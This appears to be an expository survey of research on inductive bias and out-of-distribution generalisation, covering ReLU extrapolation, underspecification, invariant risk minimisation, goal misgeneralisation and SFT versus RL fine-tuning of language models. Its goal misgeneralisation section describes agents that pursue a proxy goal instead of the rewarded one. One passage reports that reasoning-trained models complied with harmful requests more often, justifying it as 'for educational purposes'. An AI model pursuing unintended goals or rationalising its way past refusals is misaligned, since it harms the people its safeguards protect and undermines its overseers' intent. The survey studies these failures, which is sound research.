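Suppose two learners perfectly fit y = x² on examples with x between −1 and 1. The first assumes that the function is quadratic everywhere, so it predicts 9 at x = 3. The second assumes that the function continues in a straight line beyond the data. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so this learner predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3.

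More examples from the same interval can't show which prediction is right, because the true function may be x² everywhere, or x² inside the interval and 2|x| − 1 outside it. Outside the interval, these differ by (|x| − 1)², which is 0 at the edge of the data, 4 at x = 3 and 81 at x = 10. In either case, one learner is exactly right at every distance and the other's error keeps growing.

A third learner has a weaker bias. It considers every function of the form x² + c(x³ − x), and its training examples lie at −1, 0 and 1. Since x³ − x is zero at all three points, every value of c fits, and gradient descent leaves c at its random starting value. With c = 0.1, the learner is never off by more than 0.04 between −1 and 1, but it predicts 11.4 at x = 3. With c = −0.1, it predicts 6.6. Retraining from a new starting value therefore changes the prediction at x = 3 much more than the predictions near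 the data.

A strong, or restrictive, bias gives definite predictions far from the training data, but they are accurate only if the bias is correct there. If the bias is weak, those predictions depend on incidental details of training.

### How ReLU networks extrapolate

Networks with the common ReLU activation behave much like the second learner. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained them on various curved functions, then fitted straight lines to their predictions along paths leading outwards from the origin, beyond the training range. The fit was nearly perfect every time (R² above 0.99).

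A ReLU network computes a function with finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually become linear. In the experiments, this happened almost as soon as the data ended. For two-layer networks under idealised conditions (infinite width and infinitely small training steps), Xu and colleagues proved that the slope in any direction approaches a constant, and that the difference between them shrinks like 1/t at distance t. That constant depends on the training data and needn't equal the slope at the edge of the data, so a real network might not predict exactly 5 in the example.

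These networks fail outside their training range on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they succeed on a sum of absolute values, which is linear in every direction from the origin. Changing the activation changes which functions a network can extrapolate. Two-layer networks that square their internal signals extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher order. This fits the general claim, since data near the origin barely constrain the deeper network's extra freedom.

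A ReLU network can fit almost anything within the range of its training data but is quite rigid outside it. Calling its bias "weak" would therefore misdescribe how it extrapolates.

Designers can use this rigidity. The standard method for finding shortest paths in a road network repeatedly calculates each junction's distance from the start as the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting road. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues report that graph neural networks with suitable built-in operations predicted well on graphs of unseen sizes and with unseen edge lengths. Within the training range, an ordinary network can learn to approximate the built-in operation, so a test set drawn from that range may not show its benefit.

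### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what they call *underspecified* training procedures, which can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. At the peak, 30% of the population is infectious with the first pair and 4.5% with the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the starting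 value of D in the fitting program, and two forecasts that fitted the same early data could differ by orders of magnitude.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corrupted pictures have the highest of five levels of damage.

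| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would typically differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary pictures and 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures had little relation to accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer couldn't use it to pick the models that do better on corrupted pictures.

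Similar scores can also hide different rules. On ObjectNet, the ResNets' accuracies were close together, but two of them gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ImageNet. (Some increase is to be expected, since models that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree.)

The effect also appeared in language. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the task. To measure the models' reliance on gender stereotypes, they compared, for example, the similarity rating for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with the rating for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking". They correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from about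 0.3 to 0.7 across the models and depended on the random seeds used in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

These results confirm that chance differences in training matter, but they explain only part of the failure. On pixelated pictures, the average ResNet lost 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was only 2.4. All 50 networks shared most of the failure, so it must come from what they had in common, including their architecture, training data and optimiser. D'Amour and colleagues regard their test as conservative, because varying the seed produces only some of the models that fit equally well.

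They also distinguish underspecification from cases in which the wrong rule is the best one for the training data. For example, doctors sometimes mark a suspicious skin lesion with surgical ink. A classifier that uses the ink can beat one that ignores it, because the doctor may have known something that the photograph doesn't show. The intended rule then does worse on the training data, so plain training won't select it. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule does as well as any other, but the learner may still fail to choose it.

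### Building in invariance

A designer who knows what should stay the same outside the training distribution can try to build that in. Methods for *domain generalisation* train on data from several sources, called *domains*, and look for patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the best-known methods, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

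One test problem uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape is 75% accurate. The colour matches the label in 90% of pictures in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Plain training (empirical risk minimisation) favours colour, because a classifier that uses only colour is 85% accurate in training, but its accuracy falls to 10% in the test domain.

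The odds explain why IRM should reject colour. Given the colour, the odds that the label matches are 9 to 1 in the first training domain and 4 to 1 in the second, so the best final classifier differs between them. Given the shape, the odds are 3 to 1 in both. In practice, the method turns this requirement into a penalty:

loss = Σ Rₑ + λ Σ ‖∇w Rₑ‖²,

where Rₑ is the average loss in domain e, w is the final classifier and ∇w Rₑ is the slope of that loss as w changes. The slope is zero if w is already the best classifier for that domain. The constant λ sets how strong the preference is.

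*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM with plain training and seven other methods on seven image collections. In one collection, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

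Plain training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried two other ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat plain training by more than one point on average with any of the three. They think plain training did well because they used a larger network, strong image augmentation and careful tuning, and they accept that other methods might still improve with similar care.

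On the coloured digits, the way of choosing the settings decided the outcome. The figures are averages over all three choices of hidden domain:

| How the experimenters chose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Pictures from the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM can therefore work, but here it needed information from the hidden domain. Held-out pictures from the training domains, like any ordinary test set, may not reveal that a model relies on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every such method, as well as plain training, makes an untestable assumption about what stays the same.

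On a different coloured-digit problem, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found IRM no better than plain training, while a network given greyscale images performed perfectly. If a designer knows that colour is irrelevant, removing it is a stronger and simpler bias than a penalty that requires the network to learn this from the domains.

One problem is that the penalty doesn't fully enforce the principle. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that it fails in some cases on variants of the coloured digits, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that it doesn't reliably achieve invariance. The penalty can also remove too much. *DivIL* (2025) argues that if the training domains aren't varied enough, such methods may discard useful features as accidental.

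Later comparisons have mostly favoured plain training. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tuned the length, starting weights and regularisation of plain training, which then outperformed the best specialised methods of the time on the same benchmark. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), combining many models by averaging their weights or pooling their predictions also beats a single plainly trained model, and generally beats the best specialised methods. Neither technique assumes anything specific about what the domains have in common.

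*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four of the collections and reports accuracies of 59.8% for plain training with a ResNet-50, 52.2% for IRM and 61.9% for a more recent method. Plain training also reached 61.9% when a small vision transformer replaced the ResNet. The transformer gained between 2 and 6 points on three of the collections but lost 5 on the fourth, which consists of wildlife photographs.

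*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, reporting average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three collections when the pretrained part of the network stayed frozen. After fine-tuning the whole network, with photographs as the hidden domain, the new method scored 95.0%, plain training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The paper attributes this to the pretrained network already suiting photographs, which left little room for improvement. It tests fine-tuning only on this easy domain, so it doesn't settle whether the gains would survive fine-tuning when the hidden domain is harder.

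The benchmark results show that it is hard to find a bias that is correct for many different changes of domain, and that the pretrained network often matters as much as the added bias. A correct bias may still be useful, since the results don't rule this out.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a reinforcement learning agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward measured. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin.

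In one experiment, agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a coin always at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, they still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward. The reward was correct, since it gave a low score to an agent that missed the coin.

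This behaviour is the reinforcement learning counterpart of shortcut learning. Unlike the chance differences between models that D'Amour and colleagues studied, it was consistent across several random seeds. The training data did not determine whether the goal was to move right or to find the coin, and the agents' shared bias led them to move right each time. Langosco and colleagues think moving right was easier to learn than finding the coin.

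In another experiment, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line in a maze and then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape.

Even two parts of the same agent can generalise differently. The CoinRun agents' policy and value function shared most of their network and trained on the same experience. The value function gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. A policy that followed those estimates would have stayed at the wall, but when the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials.

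Varying the position of the coin greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Doing this on just 2% of levels produced a large improvement, and doing it on more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment but spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

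A little variation in the training data isn't always enough to overcome a bias. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

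### When varied data can replace a stronger bias

The layouts of the 100,000 CoinRun levels varied enough for the agents to learn skills that worked on new levels. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more such levels would not have distinguished reaching the coin from reaching that end. Variation can replace a bias only if it makes the intended rule and the alternatives give different results.

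How much of it a learner needs depends on how well the intended rule fits the training data. In CoinRun, an agent that goes for the coin loses nothing on the ordinary levels, so even a few unusual levels tip the balance in its favour. With the coloured digits, shape is right only 75% of the time, so colour remains the better guide until its average accuracy drops below that. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested two ways of adding a further domain:

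| Colour matches the label in | Average, for domains of equal size | Better guide |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% and 70% of pictures | 80% | Colour |
| 90%, 80% and 20% of pictures | 63% | Shape |

Adding the 70% domain left accuracy on the domain with the reversed colours far below accuracy on the others, while adding the 20% domain made the gap much smaller. Both additions made the data more varied, but only the 20% domain made shape the better choice for a learner that minimises its average loss.

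Adding a training domain can also add a shortcut. In an experiment in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), each digit had its own shade of grey as a background in one domain and its own texture in another. Networks trained on one domain scored 16.4% and 14.8% on plain digits, where guessing would score about 10%. Training on both domains raised the score to only 24%. A network can fit both without learning the digits' shapes, by using the shade in one and the texture in the other.

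Rare but informative situations may also have too little influence on training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals with this by choosing levels on which the agent has high *regret*, the best possible return minus the return it gets. An agent that always runs right has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the right-hand end and 10 when it misses a coin elsewhere. Training therefore shifts towards levels where the agent misses the coin. Choosing the levels with the lowest return would work less well, because it could favour levels on which no agent can earn much.

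The agent may not need rewards on the new levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end continued to learn, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere, and reportedly learned to pursue the coin. Its algorithm was designed to extend learned concepts to new situations, so the method combined the extra data with an inductive bias of its own.

Varied data sometimes help because they include the kind of input that the test uses. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, had seemed to generalise from photographs to drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared versions of CLIP trained only on natural photographs with versions trained on equally large random samples of web images, of which roughly 8% to 14% were drawings, paintings and the like. The models trained only on photographs did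 much worse on such images, whatever the size of the dataset. Much of CLIP's apparent success outside its training distribution was therefore due to similar images in its training data.

Xu and colleagues show, for one case, how much extra data can make up for a weaker bias. A linear model with two weights can learn a linear function from two examples, such as the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). They prove that a very wide two-layer ReLU network learns the function everywhere if the training data also includes the opposite inputs, (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the examples are drawn at random, the training distribution must cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some features to only positive or only negative values, or kept one constant, the networks' errors outside the training data became much larger.

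Even with complete data, the rule a learner picks can depend on what it minimises. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that is wrong 30% of the time in every domain with one that is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Plain training, which minimises average error, picks the second rule because its average is 25%, while a learner that minimises its worst error in any domain picks the first. More examples from the same domains won't change either choice.

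Data also can't replace a bias beyond the furthest training example. If the training range for y = x² widens from [−1, 1] to [−10, 10], a ReLU network can learn to predict 9 at x = 3, but beyond x = 10 it will again continue in a straight line.

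## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared on language models

If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL start from the same pretrained language model, they share its architecture and any bias it acquired in pretraining, so differences in how the resulting models generalise must come from the fine-tuning. The two methods still differ in their training data as well as their training signal, because SFT usually trains the model on answers that someone else wrote and RL on answers that it wrote itself.

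### Card games and street routes

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on two tasks. In the card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24, using each card once. In the navigation task, it follows written directions through a city and chooses what to do at each step. Each task had a text version and a version with pictures.

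After training, they changed either the rules or the pictures:

- Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the new values.
- The navigation model gave compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to use turns such as "slightly left" in the test.
- The training cards were black and the test cards red.
- The training routes were in New York and the test routes in cities around the world.

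The model was first trained with SFT. From that checkpoint, one copy continued with SFT and another switched to RL. Both used the same amount of compute. During RL, a program checked each answer and returned a reward and a message. The model could then try again.

| What changed in the test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
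| Card values, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation commands, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation commands, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows on navigation commands give the share of correct steps. RL raised every score and further SFT lowered every score, but the sizes of the changes vary a lot. With new card values, RL gained only about three points and the model still failed most of the time. The gain in new cities is much larger, but all three figures in that row could have come from a test of as few as 18 routes.

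The 1.3% for navigation is well below what picking at random among the few allowed turns should achieve. The SFT model was probably still outputting compass directions, which were no longer valid commands.

RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, every run on the card game failed, because the base model gave rambling responses in which the checking program couldn't find an answer to reward. Chu and colleagues attribute this to their base model, since DeepSeek had succeeded with RL alone on a different one. When RL started from a checkpoint overtrained with SFT, the model kept using the training rule. With the same computing budget, RL improved the score on new card values by 0.48 points if the model had one attempt per problem and by 5.99 points if it had ten.

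### The fixed-prompt explanation

If every training prompt includes the instruction that face cards count as 10, a learner can ignore the instruction without doing worse in training. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this shortcut, rather than SFT itself, caused the failures. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always used "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the Sokoban moves, and the test prompts replaced these names with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

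As in the earlier study, SFT models did well on the training version, but their scores mostly fell to near zero under new instructions. Early in training, most of their answers at least used the symbols that the prompt allowed, but this share dropped rapidly as training continued.

A "fake" environment tested the explanation directly. Its prompt specified the new names, but its scoring program accepted only the old ones, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The Qwen model solved 93% of the fake Sokoban puzzles and none of the puzzles where the new names were both specified and required. Llama scored 68% on the fake card game, close to its 71% on the ordinary one. In both cases, the model had learned the task but no longer followed the instructions. Qwen was an exception on the card game, scoring 1% on the fake version and about 24% under new card values.

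The obvious remedy is to vary the prompt. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words and told the model which move each one stood for. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried SFT on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are the results for Qwen:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, faces count as 7 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12, 13 |
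|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 25% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 70% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 87% | 80% |

Varied prompts alone solved the renaming problem in Sokoban. The training answers there came from a search program, so RL did not contribute to this result. In the card game, varied prompts helped when face cards counted as 7 but not when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the change Chu and colleagues had used. Numbers above 10 had never appeared in training, and only the models trained on reasoning could handle them.

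Lin and colleagues generated the reasoning examples with Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with RL on the same task. They sampled 16 answers per problem and kept the correct ones. SFT therefore caught up with RL on the card rule behind the original claim by imitating a model trained with RL. This is good evidence that the SFT loss doesn't prevent generalisation, but weaker evidence that a developer can do without RL.

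The RL baseline also varied in quality. For Llama on Sokoban, it reached only 43% on the training version, so its low scores on the other versions may reflect unsuccessful training rather than poor generalisation. On a card game with five cards, Llama scored 37% with RL and 23% with the best SFT recipe. For every method, Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including those with changed rules, which a developer can't do without knowing what will change.

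### When reasoning examples transfer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues asked when SFT on mathematics improves other skills. They trained several base models on 20,480 problems with long reasoning written by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only solutions with correct answers.

After one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but its other scores had barely risen or had fallen, which matches earlier reports that SFT transfers poorly. After eight passes, several of the scores that had fallen were above their starting level. Researchers who stopped after one pass would have mistaken unfinished training for a limit of SFT. Repetition itself helped, even with the number of updates held fixed. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a set of science questions, while one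 pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%.

The type of training example also made a large difference to the same 14-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the exploratory reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
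| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the arithmetic game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game contains no programming or science, so the model probably carried over a procedure, such as trying something, checking it and going back. The starting model also mattered. With identical data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, and kept writing very long answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the reasoning without learning how it works.

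Models trained on long reasoning complied with harmful requests more often, and 67.3% of their responses to such requests contained justifications like "for educational purposes". The figure was 31.0% for models trained on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. A habit of looking for ways around obstacles may generalise to looking for ways around refusals.

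Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same 14B model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general skills were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, since the two runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also had the stronger model's solutions to learn from.

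### New skills and old skills

When one model outscores another on an unfamiliar test, it may have learned something useful, or the other may have forgotten something. For *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, one with SFT on a teacher's reasoning and one with RL. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the original model scored 77.6%, the RL model 76.1% and the SFT model 30.1%, so RL's 46-point lead comes entirely from SFT's decline. On SciQ, a set of science questions, RL raised the score from 86.9% to 90.7% and SFT lowered it to 79.4%, so RL's improvement accounts for about a third of the 11.3-point gap.

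Chu and colleagues' navigation results also mix the two. The starting model could already use "left" and "right" in 80.8% of steps. SFT destroyed this ability, while RL improved it by 11 points.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied only how well a model keeps its old skills. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Since a model that learns less may also forget less, they tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that did equally well on the new task. The old skills hardly changed with RL, while gains from SFT on the new task came with substantial losses elsewhere, most of all in mathematics.

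They found the same pattern in robot control. They trained OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. RL preserved the old skill better than supervised fine-tuning did at the same level of success on the new one.

### Closeness to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. They argue that, of the many policies that can solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the starting policy, whereas SFT moves the model toward the policy its examples reflect, even if that policy is far from the starting one.

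Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are right. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives B 75% and C 25%. The KL divergence of this policy from the base policy is

0.75 log₂(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.1) = log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits.

If the model instead copies a teacher who always says C, the divergence is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. Both policies always answer correctly, but the second is much further from the original model.

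Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the rescaled policy is the closest of all policies that are always right, and that policy-gradient training converges, under suitable conditions, to the closest such policy the model can represent. An ordinary policy gradient needn't end up exactly at the rescaled policy, because its average update is larger for answers that are already likely. With an average reward of 0.4, the update is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for C, so B's share grows beyond 75%. But even if C disappeared altogether, the divergence would be only 1.74 bits.

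The figures above and the proofs use KL(tuned‖base), which averages over the tuned model's answers. The paper's rule for predicting forgetting uses KL(base‖tuned), which averages over the base model's answers. In the example, KL(base‖tuned) is infinite for both new policies, because each gives A zero probability and the base model often answers A. Real networks don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero. If each new policy keeps a total of 1% for the answers it has dropped (split evenly between A and B for the teacher's copy), the values are 3.0 and 5.6 bits. The two policies stay in the same order, but the proofs don't directly cover KL(base‖tuned).

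To test the rule, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In the new task, any even digit was a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many policies were equally right. KL(base‖tuned), measured on the digits, closely predicted how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). KL(tuned‖base) did nearly as well (0.93), while three measures of how much the weights had changed did much worse (0.34 to 0.58). The fit was looser for the language models (0.71).

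Two further experiments show that forgetting depends more on which answers a model learns to give than on whether it learns them from labels or from rewards. On the digits, where the correct labels closest to the base policy can be calculated, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

A network has no built-in reason to stay close to its starting policy just because closer policies exist. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's closeness to *on-policy data*, meaning answers that the current model writes during training. RL differs from SFT in another way, too, since it also learns from wrong answers. They separated the two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

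| | Answers written by the current model | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | SFT |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

Both on-policy methods (left-hand column) changed the model less and preserved more of its old skills than the off-policy methods did, whether or not they trained on wrong answers. This is the clearest evidence that on-policy data is responsible for the difference, although it comes from one task and one small model. It counts against a concurrent paper by Lai and colleagues, which attributed the difference to training on wrong answers.

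Closeness may not help as much with new situations. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT that kept the weights near their starting values. On Sokoban with the moves renamed as numbers, the strongest penalty raised Llama's score from 0% to 62%, but its score on the ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. Varied prompts gave 91% on both. On the card game, the penalty improved the scores under new values only modestly and badly hurt the ordinary game. Keeping a model close to its starting point can preserve its habit of reading instructions, but it also limits what the model can learn. (They tried a KL penalty as well, but two rows of those results are identical for Qwen and Llama, probably by mistake.)

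### Leaving out the hard examples

GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it in effect trains on problems of medium difficulty, whereas SFT trains on all of them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this selection explains RL's advantage. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, answered each training question eight times. The paper classed a question as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise.

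They then ran SFT on equal amounts of each kind. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 7.1 percentage points but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects in paintings and other art. Training on medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on ImageNet-R.

Next, they compared SFT on filtered data with ordinary SFT and GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on four out-of-distribution tests, two of classifying pictures and two of finding an object from a description:

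| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper gives 62.1% for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1%.) Removing the hard examples was enough to reach GRPO's average, and keeping the easy ones helped a little more. The benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding hard examples, not from concentrating on medium ones. A 5% share of hard examples lowered the ImageNet-R score by 3.7 points, and Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced much larger gradients than the others.

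The larger gradients suggest a link with how close the model stays to its starting point. An example that the model gets right only 1% of the time will usually count as hard, and learning to always answer it correctly moves the model 6.6 bits in KL divergence. A medium example requires a smaller move because the model already answers it correctly fairly often. Lu and colleagues didn't measure KL divergence, so this link remains a plausible guess.

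The picture experiments can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of on-policy data either. For a medium example, at least one of the model's eight answers was right, and a classification answer is right only if it matches the label exactly. SFT on medium examples therefore trains the model on labels it has already written itself, much as an on-policy method would. Most of these experiments also trained only a small set of added weights. When Lu and colleagues updated the whole 3B model, ordinary SFT scored 35.0% on ImageNet-R, SFT on medium examples 45.0% and GRPO 50.6%, so filtering for medium examples closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary SFT and GRPO.

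### Changes inside the network

Shi and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' internal signals. They trained a *sparse crosscoder*, a separate network that describes the internal signals of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature k has one vector for rebuilding the base model's signals and another for the tuned model's. Adding up the absolute values in each vector gives its size, and

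specificity of feature k = size in tuned model / (size in base model + size in tuned model).

A feature with sizes 1 and 1 scores 0.5 and belongs to both models equally. One with sizes 1 and 9 scores 0.9 and belongs almost entirely to the tuned model.

Most features scored around 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, many features scored above 0.8, and many others scored near 0, having largely disappeared from the tuned model. RL produced few features at either extreme. The features most specific to the SFT model appeared early in training and stayed, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing until near the end.

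This fits the idea that RL keeps a model closer to its starting point, but it doesn't show why. The SFT model had to imitate a teacher's reasoning word by word, while the RL model wrote its own reasoning and received feedback only on whether its final answer was right. On-policy data, the selection of problems of medium difficulty, or the amount of text to imitate could each have produced the difference. Running the same analysis on a model trained on its own correct answers would help separate these explanations.

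Shi and colleagues also searched for features that cause good generalisation. For each of five tests, they took the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and listed the features that were much more active in the RL model. Of the two models they studied, one had 50 features that appeared in all five lists and the other had 16. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the chosen questions. Turning them up in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of their answers to those questions.

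The choice of questions makes these effects hard to interpret. The RL model had answered all of them correctly and the base model had failed them all, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. But the features also had consistent effects on two tests not used to find them, which makes it more likely that their effects are general. It is still unknown how much of RL's advantage these features account for.

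### Learning from a stronger model

Staying close to the starting model helps only if that model already has most of what the task requires. If it doesn't, a stronger model's solutions may help more, as they did in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison on reasoning about images. Their training problems came with solutions from GLM-4.5, a much larger model. They tried SFT on those solutions, SFT on the smaller model's own correct solutions, and GRPO. The table gives the average over six benchmarks:

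| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions, medium problems only | 50.1% | 55.3% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 48.1% | 53.1% |

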